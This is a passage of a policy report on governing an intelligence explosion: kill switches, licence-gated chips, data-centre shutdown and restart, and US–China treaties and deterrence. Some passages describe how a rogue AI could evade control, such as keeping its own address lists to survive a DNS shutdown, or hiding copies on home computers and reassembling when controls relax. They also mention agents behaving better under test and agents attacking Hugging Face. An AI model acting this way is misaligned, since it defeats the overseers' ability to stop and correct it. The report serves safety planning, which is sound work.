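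*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, July 2026) describes how senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France tried to manage a simulated AI crisis. In each country, 15 to 20 officials played cabinet ministers in a scenario where criminals used a fictional AI model for large-scale cyberattacks. The officials spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis when they could have been responding to it. They had to rely on the developer's own assessment of the model, and because their government had funded the developer, acting against it meant admitting a mistake. All three problems could also arise in an intelligence explosion.

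RAND's *Infinite Potential*, an American exercise, simulated something closer to a loss of control. Participants acted as the National Security Council after rogue AI agents launched a global cyberattack. One of their main needs was to establish who or what was responsible, because other countries' reactions would depend on it.

China's national emergency response plan covers AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). In the United States, the proposed AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. Congressman Ted Lieu, one of its sponsors, announced this in July 2026, and in late November he wanted Congress to pass the bill before the session ended, Broadband Breakfast reported in *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries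 an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026). But Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, argues that lawmakers still haven't made clear who would use such a switch, what it would turn off and when that would be justified.

Warnings also have to reach decision-makers quickly. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) suggests copying CRITIC, a system that American agencies use to send urgent intelligence to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical messages took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

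### If an AI system has already spread

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three last resorts against an AI system that has spread worldwide and threatens humanity. All three might fail, and two would do enormous damage to people.

The most extreme option is to detonate nuclear weapons high above the Earth, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. One explosion would produce a strong pulse over roughly 100,000 square kilometres. Vermeer estimates that it would take 50 to 100 explosions to cover the mainland United States, and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. Even then, a windowless building with metal walls would weaken the pulse tenfold, so data centres might survive while the power grid didn't. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for the start of a war.

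Another option is to shut down the internet. Computers find websites through a directory called the domain name system, which depends on 13 root servers. Twelve organisations run these servers, and nine of the organisations are based in the United States. If all 13 stopped, most lookups would fail after about a day, once stored copies of the directory had expired. People would lose access to most of the internet, but a capable AI system could stay connected by keeping its own list of numerical addresses. Physically disconnecting the network would be harder, because it has more than 1,000 exchange points and 600 active or planned undersea cables. A shutdown would also disrupt hospitals, banks and the people fighting the AI system, who all need the internet.

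The third option is to use other AI. Vermeer describes "digital vermin", programs that would spread to the computers the rogue system is using and take up their processing power, and hunter-killer AI that would find and delete the rogue system. Both are speculative. Hunter-killer AI might need as much freedom to act as its target, in which case people could lose control of it too.

Because these options are limited, the early steps matter more. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) consider a system that runs only in data centres relatively straightforward to shut down, but they aren't sure a shutdown is technically possible once copies have spread widely across personal computers.

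### Chips that need a licence to run

A chip could be designed to stop unless a regulator regularly renewed its licence. The licence would be a short digital message, signed by the regulator, that allowed one particular chip to run for a set time or perform a set number of operations. The chip would check the signature, count down, and stop or slow drastically when the licence ran out. The regulator could shut the chip down by not renewing the licence, even if the owner refused to cooperate, had backup power or had hidden the chip.

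Choosing the length of the licence involves a trade-off. Suppose the company in the earlier example uses 640,000 H100-equivalents for research at 40% utilisation, and each chip renews its licence halfway through the term:

| Licence length | Most research compute possible after renewals stop | Licensing outage that could start stopping chips by accident |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 9 × 10^23 FLOP | 30 minutes |
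| 1 day | 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP | 12 hours |
| 30 days | 6.6 × 10^26 FLOP | 15 days |

The company could still do more than six training runs of 10^26 FLOP with a 30-day licence. A one-hour licence would force it to stop almost at once, but a brief fault at the licensing office could then take hospitals offline.

The switch would also be a target. Anyone who stole the signing key could keep forbidden chips running, and anyone who disabled the licensing office could stop every chip that depended on it. Nvidia argued in 2025 that kill switches in chips would be a gift to hackers. Requiring signatures from three of five separate offices would help, because an attacker would have to compromise three offices to forge a licence and disable three to block one. Foreign customers might also refuse to buy the chips, because a government could threaten to switch them off.

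Barnett and colleagues rated controls built into chips as low in readiness, meaning they lacked working prototypes. The millions of chips already in use would need new firmware or, if they couldn't support it securely, replacement. A simple licence couldn't distinguish a hospital's request from an AI researcher's. Scher and colleagues want chips that can securely distinguish training from inference, but such chips, like the power sensors, would miss much automated research.

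### Stopping research while hospitals stay online

Suppose the company has 800,000 chips at eight identical sites. Each site has 100,000 chips and draws 125 megawatts. At each site, the company uses 80% of the chips for research and 20% to serve customers. Its customers include hospitals, which use the models to summarise patients' records, and banks, which use them to detect fraud. An auditor finds that research is accelerating sharply, and the company agrees to stop it.

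Cutting the power to one site would stop an eighth of the research and an eighth of the customer service. To stop all the research this way, officials would have to shut all eight sites and cut off every hospital. The company itself could be much more selective:

1. Engineers set the scheduler to refuse new research jobs, then stop the AI agents, followed by the other research jobs. This could idle 640,000 chips within minutes.
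2. Security staff cancel the agents' passwords and access keys, block the research machines from the network, and copy the logs to storage that the agents can't reach.
3. Over the next hours or days, the company moves its customers to two of the sites, which have 200,000 chips for work that needs 160,000.
4. Operators power down the other six sites, which reduces the company's demand by 750 megawatts. Inspectors check that the power is off, including the backup generators.

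Keeping a third site on would protect customers against a breakdown, but it would also leave another 100,000 chips that someone could use for secret research. Auditors would have to watch any spare chips closely.

A shutdown is harder if the company no longer trusts the model its customers use. It could switch them to an older model, but a hospital would need to have tested that model beforehand. If hospitals and banks accounted for a tenth of customer use, 16,000 chips could keep serving them while everyone else lost access. But the company might not know who they all were, because many would buy access through other software firms. It would need a list of essential users before the emergency, and the hospitals would need staff who could still do the work without AI.

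Few may be ready for an emergency shutdown. In *Load-Bearing* (2026), Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky warn that operators of American critical infrastructure are adopting AI faster than they can protect against its risks. Gruetzemacher argues that better preparation would also make leaders more willing to order a shutdown, because they would know the country could cope.

### What evidence should be enough to restart

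Restarting computers too early could undo the shutdown. Gruetzemacher gives the example of an AI system that hides pieces of itself on many home computers, along with a small program that follows the news. When reports suggest that people are relaxing their controls, the program puts the system back together. Gruetzemacher therefore wants people to remove the threat before lifting the measures that contain it, and to restart computers in a restricted "safe mode" while checking them.

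The evidence required before restarting should depend on why the company stopped. If an AI system had taken unauthorised actions, investigators should be able to account for every computer it reached and every password it obtained. The company should have replaced those passwords and reinstalled the affected machines from clean copies. Nobody can prove that no hidden copy of the system exists, but gaps in the logs would be a good reason to wait to restart.

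If research simply accelerated too fast, the company should be able to explain the acceleration to outside reviewers who can see the underlying data. It should also agree on a limit for the restarted research, and show in an unannounced drill that it can stop all research jobs within minutes.

Passing tests wouldn't be enough to justify a full restart. If AI agents completed 3,000 independent test tasks without a single violation, reviewers could be 95% confident that the true rate was below about one in 1,000. But agents that did a million tasks a day could still commit up to 1,000 violations a day, and they might behave better when they recognised a test. The company should therefore restart in stages, perhaps with 6,400 research chips, then 64,000, and finally as many as the new limit allowed. Reviewers should be able to stop the restart at any stage.

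Hastings-Woodhouse proposes similar rules for an AI project run by the US government. Either technical staff or leaders could trigger an emergency pause. To move to the next stage of development, the project would have to make a positive case that it was safe, and a board of technical experts would have legal authority to refuse. At a private company, people who lose money while the chips sit idle shouldn't judge that case.

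It makes sense for stopping to be easier than restarting, but staff may hesitate to raise an alarm if every pause could last for months. A company could avoid this hesitation by allowing a quick restart when outside reviewers confirm that the alarm was false, for example because a broken meter counted the same jobs twice. If the reviewers can't explain the alarm, the research should stay paused.

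## What could governments do about one another's AI projects?

A country can slow its own AI companies only until its rivals catch up. The United States would probably have six months to a year. To gain more time, governments would have to agree on limits with their rivals or threaten to sabotage any project that went too far. Researchers have developed detailed versions of both ideas, but no government has adopted either. By December 2026, the United States and China had agreed only to discuss AI's risks, warn each other of serious incidents and keep humans involved in military decisions.

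### How long can one country hold back?

Scher and colleagues estimated in November 2025 that if American companies paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. AI Futures Project estimates about a year, because China would have less American progress to learn from. If China needed 12 months to make the progress that American companies had made in four to eight, it would be progressing at a third to two-thirds of their speed.

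Nobody has tested this. Chinese companies would still have every American model released before the pause, and they might find more ideas of their own once they had fewer to copy. But racing ahead might not protect the American lead either. The AI Futures Project thinks American companies' security is too weak to stop a determined government, so China could steal a superhuman model soon after an American company built it.

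An intelligence explosion would make a six-month lead matter far more. Suppose a Chinese company follows the r = 1.5 path from the first section six months behind an American one. Six months after the American company starts, its software is about five times better than its rival's. After a year, it is almost 40 times better. The American company would therefore be reluctant to stop, and the Chinese government would have good reason to be afraid.

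A joint pause by the two countries would last longer, but Scher and colleagues think that without global enforcement, the next closest competitor would probably catch up in a couple of years.

### A draft treaty to halt before superintelligence

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have written the full text of an agreement to stop AI from advancing towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. The United States and China would lead a coalition and sit on its Executive Council, which could later admit other powerful countries. People could go on using existing models.

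The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Other compute thresholds are much higher, largely because they are meant to keep governments informed rather than to stop anyone:

| Rule | Size of training run | What it requires | Time to reach it at the earlier 50-megawatt site |
|---|---|---|---|
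| Draft agreement, lower threshold | 10^22 FLOP | Approval and monitoring | 11 minutes |
| Draft agreement, upper threshold | 10^24 FLOP | No larger runs | 18 hours |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | The developer notifies the European Commission | 8 days |
| US executive order of 2023, now revoked | 10^26 FLOP | The developer reports to the government | 76 days |

Scher and colleagues chose low thresholds because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model. These thresholds would rule out repeating some fairly ordinary training runs, such as DeepSeek-R1's, which took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

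Members would also have to move their chips into monitored sites, since the draft allows at most 16 H100-equivalents together anywhere else. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At 40% utilisation, the chips would take 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and five years to reach 10^24, so a small hidden cluster could break the ban only slowly.

Better algorithms would soon undermine this. If they cut the compute needed by a factor of three each year, the rate Scher and colleagues use, after three years the same 16 chips could match today's 10^24 FLOP run in about ten weeks. At Epoch AI's current best guess of a factor of ten each year, the chips could do it in less than two days. Scher and colleagues fear that ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous, and they doubt that anyone could or should monitor them.

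### Restricting research

The draft therefore also restricts research that would advance general AI or make the agreement harder to verify. It allows specialised uses such as self-driving cars. Governments would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. Inspectors would check that permitted training runs used only approved methods.

Scher and colleagues point out that governments already restrict research on nuclear and chemical weapons. But AI inspectors would have to search for ever smaller amounts of compute, while nuclear inspectors don't have this problem because a bomb needs roughly as much uranium or plutonium this year as it did last year. Some AI research also needs very little equipment. A legal, unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s could run an experiment of 10^21 FLOP in about two days, and by the estimate mentioned earlier, around half of the algorithmic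 innovations behind two well-known models took less compute than that.

Much depends on watching people, which Scher and colleagues think is feasible because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. That argument is weaker now than it was in 2025. Inspectors can't interview an AI agent's colleagues or wait for it to blow the whistle, and anyone with enough chips can run more copies of it.

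Scher and colleagues acknowledge this danger. Their draft is meant to take effect before AI can automate much of AI research. After that, governments would have to control inference as well as training, which would be far more intrusive. By late 2026, OpenAI had announced its automated research intern, and METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration at Anthropic. The draft may therefore already need the stricter controls that Scher and colleagues hoped to avoid.

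### What happens if someone breaks it

Countries outside the coalition would face export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. If anyone tried to build superintelligence, members would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could then take stronger action to disrupt the project.

If a government withdrew, the others might not have long to act, because the draft lets countries keep their chips. That government could start a large training run in its existing data centres. If the coalition had dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more. Scher and colleagues decided against dismantling them because the world would lose the benefits of today's AI.

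They also concede that under the agreement the United States would lose its lead, inspectors might learn secrets, and governments would gain powers they could abuse. They reply that a race to superintelligence could put even more power in the hands of one to ten people. They admit there is no political will for the full agreement yet, and suggest starting with transparency and other confidence-building measures.

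### Plan A

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, better known as Plan A, describes how the United States and China could delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. It is written as a story about the future, but the group calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group thinks superintelligence will come eventually and wants to slow it down until the world is ready.

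*Introducing Plan A* describes a plan in which the two countries would jointly control the supply of new chips, locate existing ones and audit each other's data centres. AI companies could still develop new algorithms but would have to publish them, and an international consortium would decide which were too dangerous to use. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads AI Futures Project, argues in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* that the economy could still double in size every year during the slowdown.

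Some critics doubt governments would behave as the plan requires. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that the plan has an alarmed American president quickly take control of AI companies and bind the country to a decade-long agreement. But Congress controls legislation and spending, courts can block the president, and private companies own the data centres. The limits on presidential power described earlier support this objection.

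*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that the agreement in Plan A amounts to little more than transparency. Once countries can see how the others train AI, they bargain over which methods to ban, and more powerful countries have more say. That may be unfair, but transparency would still be useful, since a government can't bargain over a training method it doesn't know about. Kokotajlo defends Plan A only as the least bad plan he knows of.

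### The problem of stockpiled chips

Plan A holds back software from about 2030 but lets the world keep building chips, which has a safety benefit. Companies with plenty of compute can make AI more capable by running very large models that reason in readable text. If they had less compute, they might turn to smaller models that reason in "neuralese", internal numbers that people can't read.

But all those chips could make an intelligence explosion much faster if the agreement failed. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* compares them to flammable structures that people build inside a city while a fire burns outside the gates. By AI Futures Project's estimate, ten times as much compute makes an explosion about five times faster. Forethought applies this to the growth in Plan A, starting with an explosion that would have lasted a year:

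| When the agreement fails | Compute compared with 2030 | Length of the explosion |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | The same | 1 year |
| 2033 | About 100 times | About 2 weeks |
| 2040 | About 10,000 times | Less than a day |

The last row is probably too extreme, since extra chips can't speed up every step of research. But even if the true figure were a month, governments would have little time to react.

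The plan also creates a stockpile of published algorithms that the consortium has banned, and a country that broke the agreement could immediately start using all of them. By the late 2030s, many more companies and countries would have enough chips to try this.

How much this matters depends on what would have happened without the plan. If an intelligence explosion was almost certain to end in catastrophe anyway, speeding it up could hardly make things worse. But if a shortage of compute would have prevented one, the stockpile could cause the explosion the plan is meant to avoid. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, a post by a co-author of the plan, agrees that a breakdown is an underrated danger, and probably a bigger one than secret projects.

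### Giving a rival the off switch

AI Futures Project proposes "mutually assured compute destruction". The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and China would put its own in Canada. Each country's chips would also stop unless they kept receiving encrypted "continue" messages from the other. This resembles the chip licences described in the previous section, except that a rival government would issue the permission. If one country cheated, the other would withhold the messages and destroy the cheating country's data centres.

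Forethought doubts that this would work. The victim might need days to detect the cheating and destroy the chips, and by then the intelligence explosion could be over. The cheater could also have copied its new models elsewhere.

Even a government that could act in time might choose not to. In nuclear deterrence, fear of retaliation keeps each side from attacking. Here, the same fear would discourage a country from punishing a cheat, since the cheat could destroy that country's data centres in return. To prevent a quick recovery, the punishing country would also have to destroy the cheat's chip factories and robots, which by then could make up most of the physical economy.

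China would have a further reason to hesitate. In Plan A, it has more than half as much compute as the United States by 2040. But each country also keeps some chips in storage, out of the other's reach, and China has only a tenth as much compute stored as the United States. If each country destroyed the rest of the other's compute, China would fall much further behind.

Forethought suggests that reliable AI systems could bomb a cheating country's data centres without waiting for human approval. That would remove human hesitation, but a false alarm could then start a war. It would also contradict what Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in November 2026 about keeping humans involved in major military action.

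Forethought leans towards stopping the growth in chips instead and letting software improve slowly. Governments could add chips later if this proved too risky, but would find it very hard to destroy valuable chips they already had. A freeze on new chips would also be fairly easy to check, but a limit on software progress wouldn't be, and new algorithms could leak to secret projects.

### Deterrence by sabotage

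Governments might restrain each other without any agreement. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, described a system they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Under MAIM, no country would try to dominate the world with superintelligence, because each would know that its rivals would sabotage the project. Rivals might begin by secretly corrupting a training run, then attack power or cooling equipment, and finally bomb the data centre.

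Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think this is already the default, because major powers can attack each other's data centres. They want governments to make it more stable by agreeing on what would provoke an attack and by building data centres far from cities.

Deterrence wouldn't work on terrorists, so powerful countries would also have to keep large numbers of chips away from them. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, which defends the proposal, argues that countries will want their rivals to know where their chips are, just as the United States benefits when Russia knows where its fissile material is. But a chip's location reveals little about what it is being used for, and a country that expected sabotage might prefer to hide its chips.

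#### Could a rival see the danger in time?

Satellite images could show a rival what to attack but not when, because they don't reveal what the chips are doing.

Spies might obtain a company's internal records, but these could still be ambiguous. Even with Anthropic's cooperation, METR couldn't measure the company's acceleration precisely.

Acting on weak evidence would mean attacking the wrong projects. In the invented example from earlier, a government that attacked every time the sensitive test raised an alarm would be wrong more than two-thirds of the time. Bombing another country's company because of a false alarm could start a war, which is much worse than the expense of pausing a company at home.

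Governments could choose a more visible trigger, such as a huge new data centre. That would give them more time, but they would be threatening ordinary commercial projects, and they could still miss an intelligence explosion driven by software.

#### Would anyone believe the threat?

An attack on American soil would invite retaliation, so American leaders might doubt that China would risk one. Hacking is less dangerous and easier to deny, but a secret ability to hack a data centre can't deter anyone. If the attacker demonstrates it, the victim can fix the weakness.

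Sabotage might also achieve little. Destroying one of the eight sites in the earlier shutdown example would leave seven-eighths of the company's chips running, and the company would probably have copies of its models elsewhere. If the attack delayed an American company with a six-month lead by three months, the company would still be three months ahead.

Supporters can reply that a country facing permanent domination would take enormous risks to prevent it. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* says a controlled superintelligence could give its owner a "strategic monopoly on power", but adds that this would probably require undermining nuclear deterrence, which it calls a high bar. That caveat weakens the threat, because a government confident that its nuclear weapons would still protect it has less reason to risk a war over a data centre.

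The threat doesn't have to be completely believable to have some effect, though. A company might hesitate to spend billions of dollars on a project that a foreign government had even a modest chance of wrecking.

#### Could a mistake start a war?

When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the company couldn't tell at first whose AI was responsible. If similar agents had damaged a Chinese data centre, the Chinese government might have thought the United States was attacking it.

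Data centre staff could mistake an accident for sabotage, because a cooling failure looks much the same whether a pump broke on its own or a spy damaged it. Many data centres serve hospitals and banks as well as researchers, so even a limited attack could harm civilians and make retaliation more likely.

An agreement would give governments a shared definition of cheating and a chance to send inspectors before anyone attacked. It wouldn't remove the dangers described above, since Plan A also relies on the threat to destroy data centres, and the draft treaty allows for forceful action. MAIM's main advantage is that it requires neither trust nor a treaty, so it is a plausible description of what might happen if talks fail. It is much less convincing as a plan for preventing an intelligence explosion that nobody outside the company can see.

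### What the United States and China have agreed

Trump and Xi agreed at the White House in September 2026 to set up a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting serious incidents. The two governments' announcements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, except that the White House calls AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it wasn't clear which incidents would be serious enough to report or what each side would tell the other.

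*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that, before the next summit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the countries to share methods of testing advanced models before release. Sharing these methods could be a modest start on the confidence-building that Scher and colleagues recommend, and would give officials on both sides some practice in discussing how to recognize a dangerous model.

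Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific countries. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). President Biden and Xi had reached a narrower understanding about nuclear weapons in 2024. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the new agreement would work.

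Limits on AI development seem much further away. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) reports that Trump told the summit "we oppose any form of robust regulation", though he accepted that AI had some "bad elements" that needed careful management. Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), but turning that call into inspections of Chinese data centres would be harder than making it.

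The countries are also still competing over chips. The United States announced its new restrictions on remote access in the same week as the Shenzhen summit, and Bessent said the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American companies to keep their lead. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) think the restrictions could strain a fragile improvement in relations. Trump and Xi still had a tariff deal to finish and were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

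Work at the United Nations includes more countries but has less force. In 2025, the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and an annual dialogue between governments. Both cover only non-military AI, and neither can limit what a company or country develops.

The incident channel is the most immediately useful of these steps, because it could help prevent a war over an AI system that had escaped or attacked by mistake. It probably wouldn't give warning of a deliberate intelligence explosion, because a company speeding up its research on purpose isn't an accident, and neither government would have to tell the other about it unless they had agreed to count it as an incident.
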